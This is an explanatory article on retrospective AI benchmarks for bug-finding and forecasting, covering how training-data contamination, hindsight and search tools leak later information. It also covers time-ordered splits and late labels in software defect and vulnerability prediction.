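# Retrospective benchmarks of AI capability and training-data leakage

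## What retrospective benchmarks measure and how later information gets in

A retrospective benchmark tests an AI system on tasks drawn from past bugs or events with recorded answers. The evaluator picks a past date, gives the system what people could have known by then, and compares its response with what happened or came to light afterwards. When the tasks are forecasts, researchers also call the test a backtest.

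*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI system a program's source code from before developers repaired a security flaw and tests whether the system can find that flaw. It covers 95 flaws in eight open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL. The researchers work at AISLE, a security company whose own AI system had found all 95, and they wanted to see whether small, cheap models could find them again, a task known as rediscovery. The best of ten models found 65, counting a flaw as found if any of four attempts identified it.

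In the forecasting case, someone in 2026 asks a model how likely a certain 2025 event was to happen. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses 216 already settled questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The model must answer as though it were the day before the betting closed, and it may search an archive of Reddit posts that returns only those written before that day. That day is the as-of date, the past date to which the tested system's knowledge is supposed to be limited.

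Evaluators use past cases because the answers are already known. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe the ideal test of a forecaster as asking questions about future events and waiting for the outcomes. That can take months or years, too long for anyone who wants to compare this week's model with last month's. Ye and colleagues see another advantage in old betting-market questions, because the market price on the as-of date is itself a human forecast made from the same public information. With bugs, past cases also let evaluators count misses. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the evidence on AI and software flaws, rate systems by the share of their reports that prove correct, because nobody knows how many flaws a system has overlooked in live software. In a set of 95 recorded flaws, an evaluator can count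 the 30 that the best model missed.

The systems in both cases are language models: programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and that can then answer questions or, with suitable tools, search the web and run code. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of pitfalls in security research with such models, describes the usual training material as broad snapshots of the public internet collected up to a fixed date. That date is the training cutoff, after which the training data is said to contain nothing. (Paleka and colleagues regard published cutoffs as a guideline rather than a guarantee.)

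Developers keep a project's code and its history in a repository. Each recorded change is a commit, and a change that repairs a fault is a patch. A disclosed security flaw usually receives a CVE, a public identifier that anyone can use to look up a description of the flaw. Evaluators use the patch to distinguish the code with the flaw from the code without it, and they use the patch's content as the answer key. The patch is also public, so the training data of a later model may include it.

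Software engineers faced a version of this problem before language models existed. In defect prediction, a statistical model learns from a project's history which code is likely to be faulty, and researchers score it on changes whose faults they already know. If that history extends past the date of the supposed prediction, the score is a poor measure of how well the model would have done on that date.

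### Contamination and hindsight

Leakage is any route by which information from after the as-of date reaches the model or shapes the test. Contamination is leakage through training, where the training data included the task, its answer, or text that reveals the answer. Hindsight is leakage through the evaluator, who uses later knowledge to select, word, narrow or grade the tasks. Either can occur without the other, and they need different remedies.

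A question written without hindsight can still be contaminated by a model's training data. Suppose someone asked in October 2022 who would win that year's football World Cup. The wording could not reflect the result, because the tournament had not been played. But Ye and colleagues point out that a model asked the same question today names Argentina with near-certainty, because it has trained on articles written after the tournament.

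In the reverse case, the flaw is too recent to have been in the model's training data. In April 2026, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested several models on two flaws that the AI company Anthropic had described ten days earlier. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already in use before Anthropic's description appeared. It missed one of the flaws in all eight attempts when given the whole file, but identified at least two of that flaw's three elements every time when given only the faulty function (a single named block of code). Only someone who had read the disclosure could have known which function to cut out. Semgrep sells code-analysis tools and has an interest in showing that narrowing the search matters, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to that interest.

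### Four points of entry

Later information can enter through the training data, task selection, the tools the system uses during the run, and grading.

**Training data.** Developers of language models collect copies of public repositories, and a copy made after a bug is fixed contains the patch. *BenchChecker* (2026), a method for auditing bug-fixing benchmarks, gives two conditions for a patch to have entered a model this way: the repository was in the training set, and the patch was added to the code before the cutoff and was still there at that point. The second condition is easy to check from public history, but the first usually isn't, because companies seldom publish what they trained on. Simecek and colleagues therefore say that contamination "cannot be excluded" for their 95 flaws, all of which are public.

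Later information can leak into a forecast even if the benchmark question never appears in the training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives the example of whether a country would enter a recession by the end of 2023. If the as-of date is early 2023 and the training cutoff is a year or so later, the model has trained on text from the months in which the recession did or did not happen. Reports of the outcome are the most obvious leak, but articles about layoffs or interest rates would also push the forecast toward the right answer. Searching the training data for the question's wording would not find these reports or articles.

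Contamination therefore depends on the model as much as on the test. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a collection of flaws in Java programs, marks each flaw as "risky" for a given model if its CVE appeared before that model's cutoff and "clean" if it appeared later. For one small model with a cutoff of February 2023, all 12,139 items in a test set split by time were clean. The same items would not all be clean for a model trained in 2026. The problem is worst for the most capable models, which evaluators most want to test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that these models tend to have the latest cutoffs, which leaves the fewest settled events that could not have been in their training data.

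Evaluators cannot rely on an instruction to ignore everything after the as-of date to keep later information out of a model's answers. Li and colleagues tested this instruction on nine models with 477 forecasting questions. The models were much more accurate on questions settled before every model's cutoff than on questions settled after every cutoff, and the instruction closed 48% of that gap. Some of the remaining gap may have a cause other than leakage, such as easier questions in the earlier group, and the researchers ran further checks on this.

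**Task selection.** The evaluator already knows the outcomes when choosing the tasks. Paleka and colleagues show that in forecasting, the fact that a question already has an answer can reveal that answer. In bug-finding tests, hindsight more often narrows the search. Simecek and colleagues use the answer key to choose between one and seven files for the model to examine, including the faulty one. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, removed CVE identifiers, dates and descriptions from their prompts but still used the public patch to choose the file.

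Both teams state this openly, and the design is legitimate as long as readers understand that the score measures how well a model recognises a flaw inside the right file, which is only part of finding one in a large project. Even with this help, only 6 of 54 attempts hit the target when David and Gervais ran three models on six flaws, three times each.

A model that cannot have memorised an answer may still look it up during the run. *SIExBench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can repair code that exposes sensitive information, names two ways: searching the web, and reading the project's later commits, which contain the repair, if the evaluator leaves them in the system's copy of the repository.

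Filtering search results by date only partly keeps later information out. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) tested three models on 827 questions that resolved after all three models' training cutoffs, which rules out contamination. They split each model's stated reasoning into single claims, dated the claims, and weighted them by how much each moved the forecast. Without search, at most 0.6% of this weighted reasoning rested on information from after the as-of date. With date-filtered search, the figure was between 16.7% and 18.5%. The later information must have come from the search results, so a search tool can leak it even when the model's training data does not. These percentages do not translate directly into points on the score.

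**Grading.** The person or program that compares a response with the recorded answer knows that answer, so a lenient grader may read the true flaw into a vague report that mentions the right file. Simecek and colleagues guard against this by giving credit only when a report matches the recorded flaw's code path, root cause, attack condition and impact. However, their grader is itself a language model, and no human has audited its verdicts.

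Hindsight in grading can also lower a score. In one of David and Gervais's runs, a model that was assigned one flaw reported a different one in the same file, which was real and belonged to another task in the set. The researchers counted the attempt as a failure on its assigned task and recorded the discovery separately. That seems right, but a benchmark that recorded only the result on the assigned task would have missed the discovery. Automatic tests can likewise fail correct repairs. Developers usually write such a test alongside their own patch, and it may require details of that patch that another correct repair would lack. *SIExBench* corrected tests for this reason in 57 of its 161 tasks.

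### Skill, recency and leakage

Zhang and Stadie divide a backtest score into skill, recency and leakage. Skill, which the evaluator wants to measure, is how well the model reasons from what it may legitimately use. Recency is the model's legitimate advantage on matters close to its training cutoff, about which it has read more. Leakage is the part of the score that comes from later information. Zhang and Stadie mean only memorised outcomes, but points gained through tools or helpful task selection distort a score in the same way and also count as leakage.

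An invented example shows why the division matters. An evaluator puts 100 yes-or-no questions about the second half of 2025 to two models, with 30 June 2025 as the as-of date. Model A has a training cutoff at the end of June 2025, and Model B at the end of March 2026. Each gets 70 right. Imagine that one could see where the correct answers came from:

| | Skill | Recency | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
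| Model A | 60 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Model B | 55 | 5 | 10 | 70 |

Suppose someone now wants to use one of the models to forecast future events. Model B immediately loses its ten leaked answers, because no text about the outcomes exists yet. If the developers keep both models' training up to date, A should continue to get about 70 and B about 60. If they stop updating them, the recency points gradually disappear too, leaving A with 60 and B with 55. A is the better choice in both cases, which the original scores did not show.

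Recency is hard to distinguish from contamination because both produce the same pattern. A model does better on events near or before its cutoff if it remembers the outcomes, but also if it only knows the background well. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their documented cutoffs, so that no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, a pattern auditors usually read as leakage. They also prove that no number of scores can separate the three parts without an outside reference. Bug tests presumably have a recency component too, since a model trained last year will know a software library's current conventions better than one trained five years ago, whether or not it has seen a particular patch.

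### What depends on the score

AI companies use such measurements to decide how to release a model. Lbath and colleagues note that the leading developers have set thresholds of cyber capability that determine which safeguards a model needs before release, and that they assess models against these thresholds mostly through internal evaluations. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a primary reason was the model's measured ability to turn flaws into working attacks.

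Known bugs had by then become a weak basis for such a decision. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that the model had nearly saturated Anthropic's existing benchmarks, and that success on known flaws is hard to tell apart from a remembered solution. They therefore tested it on flaws that nobody had yet discovered. This is a prospective test, meaning that the answers do not exist, or are not public, when the system responds. It removes the worry about memory, but it does not show how many flaws the model failed to find.

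The harm from an inflated score depends on how the score is used. A company that overrates a model's ability to attack software may restrict it unnecessarily, while a hospital or ministry that overrates a forecasting system may act on bad forecasts. Each new model also trains on more recent data than its predecessor, so leakage affects more of its answers to a fixed set of past questions, and the resulting rise in scores can be mistaken for progress. Underrating a model is at least as serious a mistake in security work, where an evaluator who attributes a high score to memorization, without estimating how much memorization contributed, may approve a model that really can find the flaws.

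## Splitting data by time in defect prediction

A team can use a defect predictor to review its riskiest code first. To build one, researchers take items from a project's history, which can be files, commits or even single lines, and describe each with numbers called features. For a commit, these might include how many lines it added, how many files it touched and how long its author has worked on the project. The researchers label each item defective or clean from the later record of repairs, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that links features to labels.

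Researchers test the predictor on items held back from training, comparing its predicted labels with the true ones. They often score it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are defective) with recall (the share of defective items that are flagged). Another common measure, the AUC, is the probability that the predictor ranks a random defective item above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both scores can change a great deal depending on which items are held back.

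### Random cross-validation

In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers shuffle the items, divide them into ten equal parts, train on nine and test on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, then average the scores. The method uses all the data and suits items that have no order. Commits are ordered in time, however, so after a shuffle, a predictor tested on a change from March may have been trained on changes from April to December. *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models* (Bangash, Sahar and colleagues, 2019) calls this time travel.

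Training on later changes helps a predictor even if no feature contains future information, partly because those changes show how common defects will become. In the data that Bangash and colleagues used, 15% of the classes (named units of code) in version 1.3 of the program Xerces were defective in September 2000. In version 1.4, four months later, the figure was 74%. A predictor trained on part of version 1.4 has learned that most of its classes are defective, which nobody could have known in September. Later changes also show which particular code is prone to defects. If a rewritten module keeps breaking all summer, a predictor trained on the summer's changes will rate that module's spring changes as risky too.

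Falessi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Need of Preserving Order of Data*, reviewed 51 journal studies from the preceding decade. They found that 31 used this kind of cross-validation and only six kept the data in order. They then tested whether the validation method matters when picking a predictor. For each of two industrial and 12 open-source projects, they set aside the last release, used the earlier ones to choose among nine learning algorithms, and checked the chosen algorithm on the last release. Walk-forward validation, which trains on all releases so far and tests on the next, led to the most accurate choice in both industrial projects and 10 of the open-source ones. It still overestimated accuracy more often than it underestimated it, though less than the two methods that ignore order. The share of defective classes had shifted between the first and second half of the history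 in both industrial projects and 83% of the open-source ones.

*KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) measures this inflation on 78,206 commits from 11 open-source projects. Gradient boosting, a standard algorithm, had an average F1 of 0.720 when the commits were split at random, 0.636 when it judged each commit in order of arrival and was retrained regularly, and 0.583 when it was trained once on an early block and tested on a later one. The three tests ranked the same way for two simpler predictors, which scored 0.03 and 0.08 higher with random splits than when judging commits in order of arrival. Some of this difference may come from the amount of training data, since the in-order predictors began work after only 5% of each project's history. A time-ordered test can also be too harsh. *KG-Commit* attributes the lowest figure to the predictor going stale, a problem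 that a team would avoid by retraining its tool every few weeks.

### The time-ordered procedure

1. Date every item and sort the items by date.
2. Choose a cut date and train only on items from before it.
3. Leave a gap after the cut, and neither train nor test on items that fall inside it.
4. Test on a window of items that begins when the gap ends.
5. Move the cut forward, retrain, and test on the next window. Repeat until the data run out.
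6. Report the score for each window as well as the average.

Researchers must use only training data for everything they fit. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn that selecting features or rescaling numbers on the whole data set before splitting it inflates scores. The threshold above which a predictor flags an item must also be set from training data. Hesamolhokama and colleagues recalculated theirs every 150 commits, using only past commits.

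The gap gives people time to find and fix faults in the newest training items, which would otherwise look clean because they are new. Bangash and colleagues left a six-month gap and suggest that a gap should ideally match the time it takes for a bug to be reported and fixed. In *KG-Commit*, a commit's label became available only after 50 further commits. The researchers also tried delays from 0 to 200 commits, and scores hardly changed except in one small project. A gap may therefore have little effect on scores, but confirming that requires trying several lengths.

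When the cut moves forward, the training window can grow or stay the same length. An expanding window keeps everything since the start of the project, which helps when data are scarce. A sliding window drops the oldest items, which may describe code and habits that no longer exist. Falessi and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which predictors became more accurate without the oldest data. Bangash and colleagues tried both kinds of window on five prediction techniques, and the average F1 differed by at most 0.01. They suggest training on the whole past to test a coming release, and on a limited window when a major release has changed the system entirely.

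Security researchers adopted rolling evaluation early for a related problem, predicting which published flaws attackers will use. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) estimated the probability that a flaw would be used within twelve months of its disclosure. Their data covered 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018, of which attackers had used 3.7%. They validated the system on a rolling window in which the training data always came before the test data, and ran a random five-fold split only for comparison. They note that a rolling test cannot use the full data set for validation. A strict gap between training and test data would have excluded much more, because an outcome that takes twelve months to settle needs a twelve-month gap, half of their two years of data.

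### One history under five splits

The following invented history has ten commits in two projects, Atlas and Birch. Each changed file is one item to predict.

| Commit | Date | Release | Files changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 January | Atlas 1.0 | parser |
| 2 | 5 February | Atlas 1.0 | parser, cache |
| 3 | 20 February | Birch 1.0 | login |
| 4 | 15 March | Atlas 1.0 | cache |
| 5 | 8 April | Birch 1.0 | login, report |
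| 6 | 2 May | Atlas 2.0 | parser, network |
| 7 | 25 May | Birch 1.0 | report |
| 8 | 18 June | Atlas 2.0 | cache, network |
| 9 | 9 July | Birch 2.0 | login |
| 10 | 1 August | Atlas 2.0 | parser |

For the split by time, the cut is 30 April and the gap is the month of May.

| Split | Training | Test | What should not be in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| By commit, at random | 1, 2, 4–7, 9, 10 | 3, 8 | Six commits later than commit 3 |
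| By file | parser, network, login | cache, report | Later changes, and the other half of commits 2, 5 and 8 |
| By project | Atlas | Birch | Four Atlas commits later than commit 3 |
| By release | All 1.0 commits | All 2.0 commits | Commit 7, which is later than commit 6 |
| By time | 1–5 | 8–10 | Nothing |

In the next round, the cut moves to 31 May and the gap moves to June, so the test set is commits 9 and 10. An expanding window now trains on commits 1 to 7, and a four-month sliding window trains on commits 2 to 7.

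The split by release goes wrong here only because the two projects released on different schedules. Within one project it keeps the data in time order, but most files appear in both the training and test data. Hesamolhokama, Rohani and colleagues (2025) write in *From Illusion to Insight* that often more than 80% of a project's files persist from one version to the next, and that few change between clean and defective. A predictor that repeats each file's old label can then score well while missing every file that has just become defective, though it would have done badly on Xerces 1.4. This is not leakage, because the old labels were available at the time, but a high score mostly reflects how little changed between the versions.

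Splitting by project instead measures how well a predictor does on a project it has never seen, and scores can be much lower. In *JavaVulBench*, a small code model called UniXcoder had an F1 of 0.446 on flaws split at random and 0.298 when the test projects were absent from training. Another, CodeBERT, fell to zero on both the project split and the time split because it labelled every item as free of flaws. Baygin and colleagues give a general rule for choosing a split, which is to identify what will be new when the predictor is in use and place each unit of that kind entirely in training or entirely in test. If a team will apply the tool to next month's commits in its own project, the test commits should be new, but the project need not be. Repeating a split many times does not help if the unit is wrong, because the scores may agree closely and still not show how well the predictor will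 do in use.

### Scores that change with the period tested

A score from a single cut date may not hold for other periods. Bangash and colleagues tested this with five published techniques for cross-project prediction, in which a model trained on some projects predicts defects in others. They sorted 33 versions of 14 open-source projects, released between 1999 and 2009, into half-year periods. They trained and tested each technique at every possible cut with many window lengths, always leaving a one-period gap between the training and test data and never using the same project in both. They called a technique's result stable if the standard deviation of its scores was below 0.05.

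None of the five techniques had a stable F1 score, with standard deviations ranging from 0.054 to 0.091. The best technique scored above 0.8 at one cut and about 0.35 at the next, half a year later. It stayed first throughout, but the order below it changed. The technique that came last under cross-validation came second in two of the four time-ordered set-ups, and the one that had been second fell as low as fourth. Someone choosing a technique by cross-validation might therefore have rejected the second-best.

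The averages, however, were nearly the same under both methods. The best technique had a mean F1 of 0.492 under cross-validation and 0.487 in time order, and the differences across all techniques and measures were small or negligible. The main problem with cross-validation in this study was that a single average hid large swings, not that it inflated the score.

It is less clear that time caused the swings. AUC was stable for all five techniques, and F1 depends on the share of defective items, which varied widely between releases. The instability remained when Bangash and colleagues balanced the two classes, but balancing discards data, which adds noise. Different projects also dominate different years. The researchers say they cannot tell whether time is the main cause. Their data also had no dates for bug reports and fixes, so some later knowledge may have remained in the labels. Whatever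 the cause, a score from one period is weak evidence about the score in another.

### Items that share an origin

A random split can leak the answer even when all the data come from one short period and every feature was available at the start. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) tried to predict how long each of 32.5 million lines added to 120 repositories would last. In a diagnostic run, a model predicted which lines from one half-year would disappear within ninety days. Gurov split the lines by file, so that no file appeared in both the training and test sets, and the model's AUC was 0.92. Gurov did not believe this result, which was too good to be explained by anything else in the study.

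To find the cause, Gurov kept the model and the lines the same and changed only the split. The measure was concordance, the share of pairs of lines that the model puts in the right order of survival, where 0.5 is chance. (It is not the same measure as the AUC, so the 0.92 does not belong in this series.) For lines that developers removed in bulk or along with the whole file, the results were:

| How training and test lines were separated | Concordance |
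|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By the commit that added them | about 0.75 |
| Forward in time | 0.72 |

The features described each line, its author, its file and its commit as they stood when the line was added, so they contained no later information. But lines in the training and test sets could share an outcome. Suppose a developer adds an experimental feature in one commit, with 200 lines spread over three files, and the team abandons it two months later. A split by file may put two of those files in the training set and the third in the test set. The model learns from the first two that lines with this author, date and commit size were soon removed. It can then predict the removal of the lines in the third file without having learned anything about what makes code last.

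Gurov considered whether the leak came instead from lines that were removed together. Keeping all lines from one removal on the same side of the split lowered the concordance only to 0.77, while keeping all lines from one originating commit together lowered it to about 0.75. Gurov concludes that being added together matters more than being removed together. The two figures are close, so the evidence for this is modest, but both show that a split by file separates the lines too weakly. Scoring each project separately did not fix the problem either, since concordance within projects was 0.71 when split by file and 0.61 when split forward in time. A second sample of lines gave similar results.

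The forward figure of 0.72 was at the high end. When Gurov repeated the forward test at five cut dates, concordance for removed lines ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on which projects were discarding code at the time. Small local edits were easier to predict, and their concordance varied less, from 0.70 to 0.76. Gurov therefore recommends testing forward in time, within projects and at several dates, and reporting the spread.

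### What carries over to language models

A defect prediction researcher who wants to know how a method would have performed in 2019 can retrain it on data up to 2018, often in minutes. The evaluator of a finished language model cannot change the training data, so they must split the test tasks by date instead. They keep the tasks whose answers became public after the model's training cutoff and set the others aside or score them separately.

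Most of the procedure still applies after this change. The training cutoff replaces the cut date, and a gap after it guards against an inaccurately stated cutoff. If a developer states a model's cutoff as the end of June 2025, an evaluator might leave a three-month gap and use only bugs whose fixes became public from October onwards. To move the cut forward, the evaluator can add newer tasks as they appear or test models with different cutoffs. The evaluator no longer has to choose between an expanding and a sliding window, since that choice concerns training. Splitting by project no longer protects against leakage, because a language model may have been trained on every public repository.

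A defect researcher can isolate the effect of later data by giving the same test items to two versions of a predictor, one trained with those data and one without. An evaluator who compares a language model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff lacks this control, because the tasks differ. Bangash and colleagues and Gurov measured swings in time-ordered tests, so a lower score after the cutoff does not by itself prove that the model remembered the earlier answers.

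Related tasks must stay together, as lines from one commit should. Suppose one commit repairs three flaws, and the project publishes CVEs for two of them in May and for the third in November. If a model's cutoff is in June, sorting by CVE date would count the third flaw as safe, although its repair had been public since May. Every task in a group should take the earliest date on which any of the group's answers was public. Copies of one flaw in several projects should also be grouped, as should forecasting questions that depend on one event, such as who wins an election and by how much. If the evaluator uses some tasks to refine the model's instructions and others for the final score, each group should be used for only one of these purposes.

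Grouping also affects how much we can conclude from a score. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent cases if the claim is about new people. When Gurov allowed for the fact that lines in the same repository tend to have similar outcomes, the margins of error on fifteen estimated effects became 2.4 to 19 times as wide. The 95 flaws that Simecek and colleagues collected come from eight projects, so a margin of error that treats them as 95 independent tests is probably too narrow.

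## Labels that arrive late in defect prediction

Sorting code by date does not keep all later knowledge out of a test, because a file's label may be newer than the file. A file that a data set marks as vulnerable today may have been considered clean at the predictor's training date.

Take an invented image library with a flaw in its decoder file that nobody notices for four years:

| Date | Event | What people believe about the decoder |
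|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | A developer rewrites the decoder and sets a size limit too high | Clean |
| June 2021 | The team trains a defect predictor on the project's history | Clean |
| February 2022 | The predictor flags the decoder after a small edit, and a reviewer finds nothing wrong | Clean |
| September 2023 | An outsider reports the flaw, and the team corrects the limit | Vulnerable since March 2019 |

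In 2026, a researcher rebuilds the 2021 predictor to find out how good it was. The researcher downloads the project's history with its current labels and trains only on code from before June 2021. The split by date is correct, but the decoder is now labeled vulnerable in the training data, which nobody knew until September 2023. The rebuilt predictor therefore learns to treat code like the decoder's as dangerous, which the original had learned to treat as safe. If the developer made the same mistake in other files, the rebuilt predictor will probably find more of those files than the original did.

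To rebuild the predictor properly, the researcher has to use the labels the team had on the training date. That means labeling the decoder clean, as the team believed it was in 2021, even though this is wrong. Scoring should use the best labels available now, because the team took the February 2022 warning for a false alarm when it was correct.

### Tracing a fix back to its cause

Nobody can label a commit as defective when a developer makes it. Researchers infer the label later from the repair, usually with the SZZ algorithm, which takes its name from the initials of its three inventors. Sahar, Bangash and colleagues (2022), in *IRJIT*, describe how it works:

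1. Find a fixing commit, meaning one that refers to an issue marked as fixed in the project's issue tracker.
2. Compare the code before and after the fix to see which lines changed.
3. Search the version history for the commits that introduced or modified those lines.
4. Label these commits defective if they are older than the bug report.

Sahar and colleagues, like several earlier teams, treat as clean every commit that SZZ does not label defective. In the image library, the September 2023 fix changes the line with the size limit. The version history shows that this line dates from the March 2019 commit, so SZZ labels that commit defective.

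The first step fails if nothing connects the flaw to its fix. *A Manually-Curated Dataset of Fixes to Vulnerabilities of Open-Source Software* (2019) covers flaws whose fixes people looked up by hand. It estimates that over 70% of these flaws had no link to a code repository in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of CVEs. An automatic method that relies on those links would miss the fixes, and the commits that caused the flaws would stay labelled as clean.

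The third step can identify the wrong commit. If someone had renamed a variable on the faulty line in 2020, a simple version of SZZ would select the renaming commit and date the flaw a year too late. If the original mistake had been a missing check, the fix might only add lines, leaving no old line to trace. A fix that also tidies neighbouring code can lead SZZ to commits unrelated to the flaw.

In *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show how much the labels depend on the method. They traced the fix for one OpenSSL flaw from 2024 with two variants of SZZ. One variant follows the affected code back through several revisions and the other stops at the preceding one, and they led to different commits as the source of the flaw. Results differed even more between methods for finding the fixes. Using the same information about OpenSSL, a strict rule-based method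 and one that uses a language model had only 16 fixes in common, with 113 found only by one method and 145 only by the other.

Tran and colleagues then measured the effect on just-in-time vulnerability prediction, which judges each commit as soon as a developer submits it. They combined four ways of finding fixes with four ways of finding the commits that caused the flaws, and built 28 data sets from OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. They trained six models on these data sets and tested them all on the same carefully checked set, so that any difference came from the training labels. For classifying commits and ranking them by risk, the best combination used manually identified fixes and traced them with the SZZ variant designed for security flaws. It did significantly better than 11 of the 15 alternatives. For pointing to the risky lines within a commit, the best combination used the strict automatic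 method to find fixes and a language model to trace them. It beat seven of the 15 alternatives.

The strict automatic method did about as well as manual labelling for classification and ranking, so a team that cannot afford manual labelling loses little on those tasks by using it. Two published scores for the same kind of model may differ only because the researchers labelled their training data differently.

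Labels can also mark the wrong code as faulty. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) manually checked samples of the "vulnerable" labels in widely used data sets. In the three sets of real code, 80%, 54% and 29% of the sampled labels were correct. Big-Vul, the set with 54%, labels a function vulnerable if a security patch changed any of its lines, even incidentally. Croft and colleagues did not check the "non-vulnerable" labels because no method can reliably establish that code has no flaws.

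### Verification latency and the 90-day wait

Even a perfect tracing method can't identify a change as buggy until someone fixes the bug. Researchers call the delay between a code change and the discovery of its true label "verification latency." A team that keeps retraining a predictor must decide how to treat changes whose labels are still unknown. The usual solution is to set a waiting time and count a change as clean if nobody has linked a bug to it by the time it ends.

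In *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (2019), Cabral, Minku and colleagues credit Tan and colleagues with showing in 2015 that researchers who ignore this delay get over-optimistic results. Tan's team collected changes in batches, held each batch back until a waiting time had passed, and trained on all the batches released so far. They did not study how long defects usually take to surface, so they had little basis for choosing the waiting time.

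Cabral and colleagues measured the delay between a faulty change and its repair in ten open-source projects with six to fourteen years of history. The delays ranged from one day to 4,210 days (about eleven and a half years). The median delay per project ranged from 15 to 416.5 days, and in eight of the ten projects it was below 90 days or not far above.

Cabral and colleagues settled on waiting 90 days before labeling a change clean. A longer wait would produce fewer false "clean" labels, but the predictor would learn from older examples, and a project's code and habits change. An earlier study had recommended training only on changes from the past 90 days for that reason. If a change labeled clean later proves faulty, Cabral and colleagues correct its label and give it to the predictor again.

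This compromise leaves many labels wrong for a long time. In each of the ten projects, a quarter of the faulty changes took more than 139 days to be found, so a predictor with a 90-day wait first learned from them as examples of clean code. In Tomcat, a web server, a quarter took more than 871 days. The true delays must be longer, because the study's data, collected around the end of 2017, included only defects found by then. The longest delay came from Tomcat, whose records started in March 2006, so the data could not have included a delay of more than twelve years.

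Late labels can also be mistaken for a change in the software. In the Camel project, the share of faulty changes fell from about 40% at the start to under 10% at the end. Cabral and colleagues suggest that the software may have matured, or that people found defects faster in the early years. People had also had the least time to find faults in the newest changes. The same distortion is likely to affect comparisons of a bug-finding system's results on old and new code, because the newer code will seem to contain fewer bugs.

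Delaying labels by a fixed amount does not fully reproduce real verification latency. Hesamolhokama and colleagues held labels back for up to 200 commits and saw hardly any effect on their scores. But holding back a correct label only deprives the predictor of an example for a while. With real verification latency, the predictor may learn from a false label before the correct one arrives.

### Scores with the labels of the day

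Late labels matter more for security flaws than for ordinary bugs, because security flaws are rarer and harder to identify. Jimenez, Rwemalika and colleagues (2019) ran the main test of how late labels affect vulnerability prediction in *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities*, using the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic. They trained predictors on earlier releases to identify the vulnerable files in the next one, based on code metrics and on the names of the functions and libraries that a file uses.

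Jimenez and colleagues labelled the training files in two ways. With unrealistic labelling, they used every flaw known when they ran the study, so a file counted as vulnerable even in releases from before its flaw was discovered. With realistic labelling, they used only the flaws known at the time of the release and treated all other files as clean. They labelled the files in the test release the first way in both cases, so only the training labels differed.

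Accuracy fell steeply with realistic labels in *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (Paramitha, Feng and Massacci, 2025). For Linux, one of the projects, precision was on average 73.5% lower and recall 43.5% lower. For OpenSSL, another of the projects, precision was on average 37.0% lower and recall 8.7% lower, though the difference in recall varied a great deal.

*Learning from What We Know* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2022), a later study by some of the same researchers, covers all three projects, including Wireshark. It compares existing methods with the researchers' new one, using realistic labels. Its figures imply that the existing methods found only about 4% of the vulnerable files on average. Those methods scored about 0.1 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

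The new method avoids the doubtful labels by learning only from files with a known flaw, comparing the code before and after the fix. It found 58% of the vulnerable files and had a coefficient of 0.39. Garg and colleagues had an interest in a good result for their own method, and it also uses a different kind of model. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that false "clean" labels caused much of the older methods' poor performance.

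### Relabelling by calendar date

Paramitha and colleagues argue that both of these labelling schemes are flawed. Labels from the whole history include flaws that nobody had discovered at the time. Labels that change only from release to release avoid this in training but are too conservative. People usually discover and patch a flaw after the vulnerable version has come out, so a training set with only the flaws known at each release contains very few vulnerable files. Releases are also awkward units of time because some projects publish two on the same day, and projects often time a release to coincide with the announcement of a flaw that it fixes.

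Their other objection is that Jimenez and colleagues tested against today's labels, which developers did not have at the time. This is a fault if the test is meant to estimate how many warnings a team's reviewers would have accepted in 2021, because that requires the 2021 labels. But the later labels are needed to check whether the predictor was right.

Paramitha and colleagues instead rebuild the data set for each calendar year. To simulate the end of 2014, for example, they:

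1. keep only entries whose CVE was public by then, and drop the rest;
2. train a model on 80% of these entries, and use another 10% to tune it;
3. test it on the last 10%, which gives the score that a researcher would have published at the time;
4. test it again on entries whose CVEs appeared during 2015, which gives the score that a user would have seen.

They did this with five models on four data sets: Linux, OpenSSL, the PDF library Poppler, and a mixed collection. They left out Wireshark because all its flaws in their source had become public in the same year. For three of the five models, recall was significantly higher in the first test than in the second. For these models, a randomly chosen score from the first test had a 70% to 75% chance of being higher than one from the second. Precision did not differ significantly.

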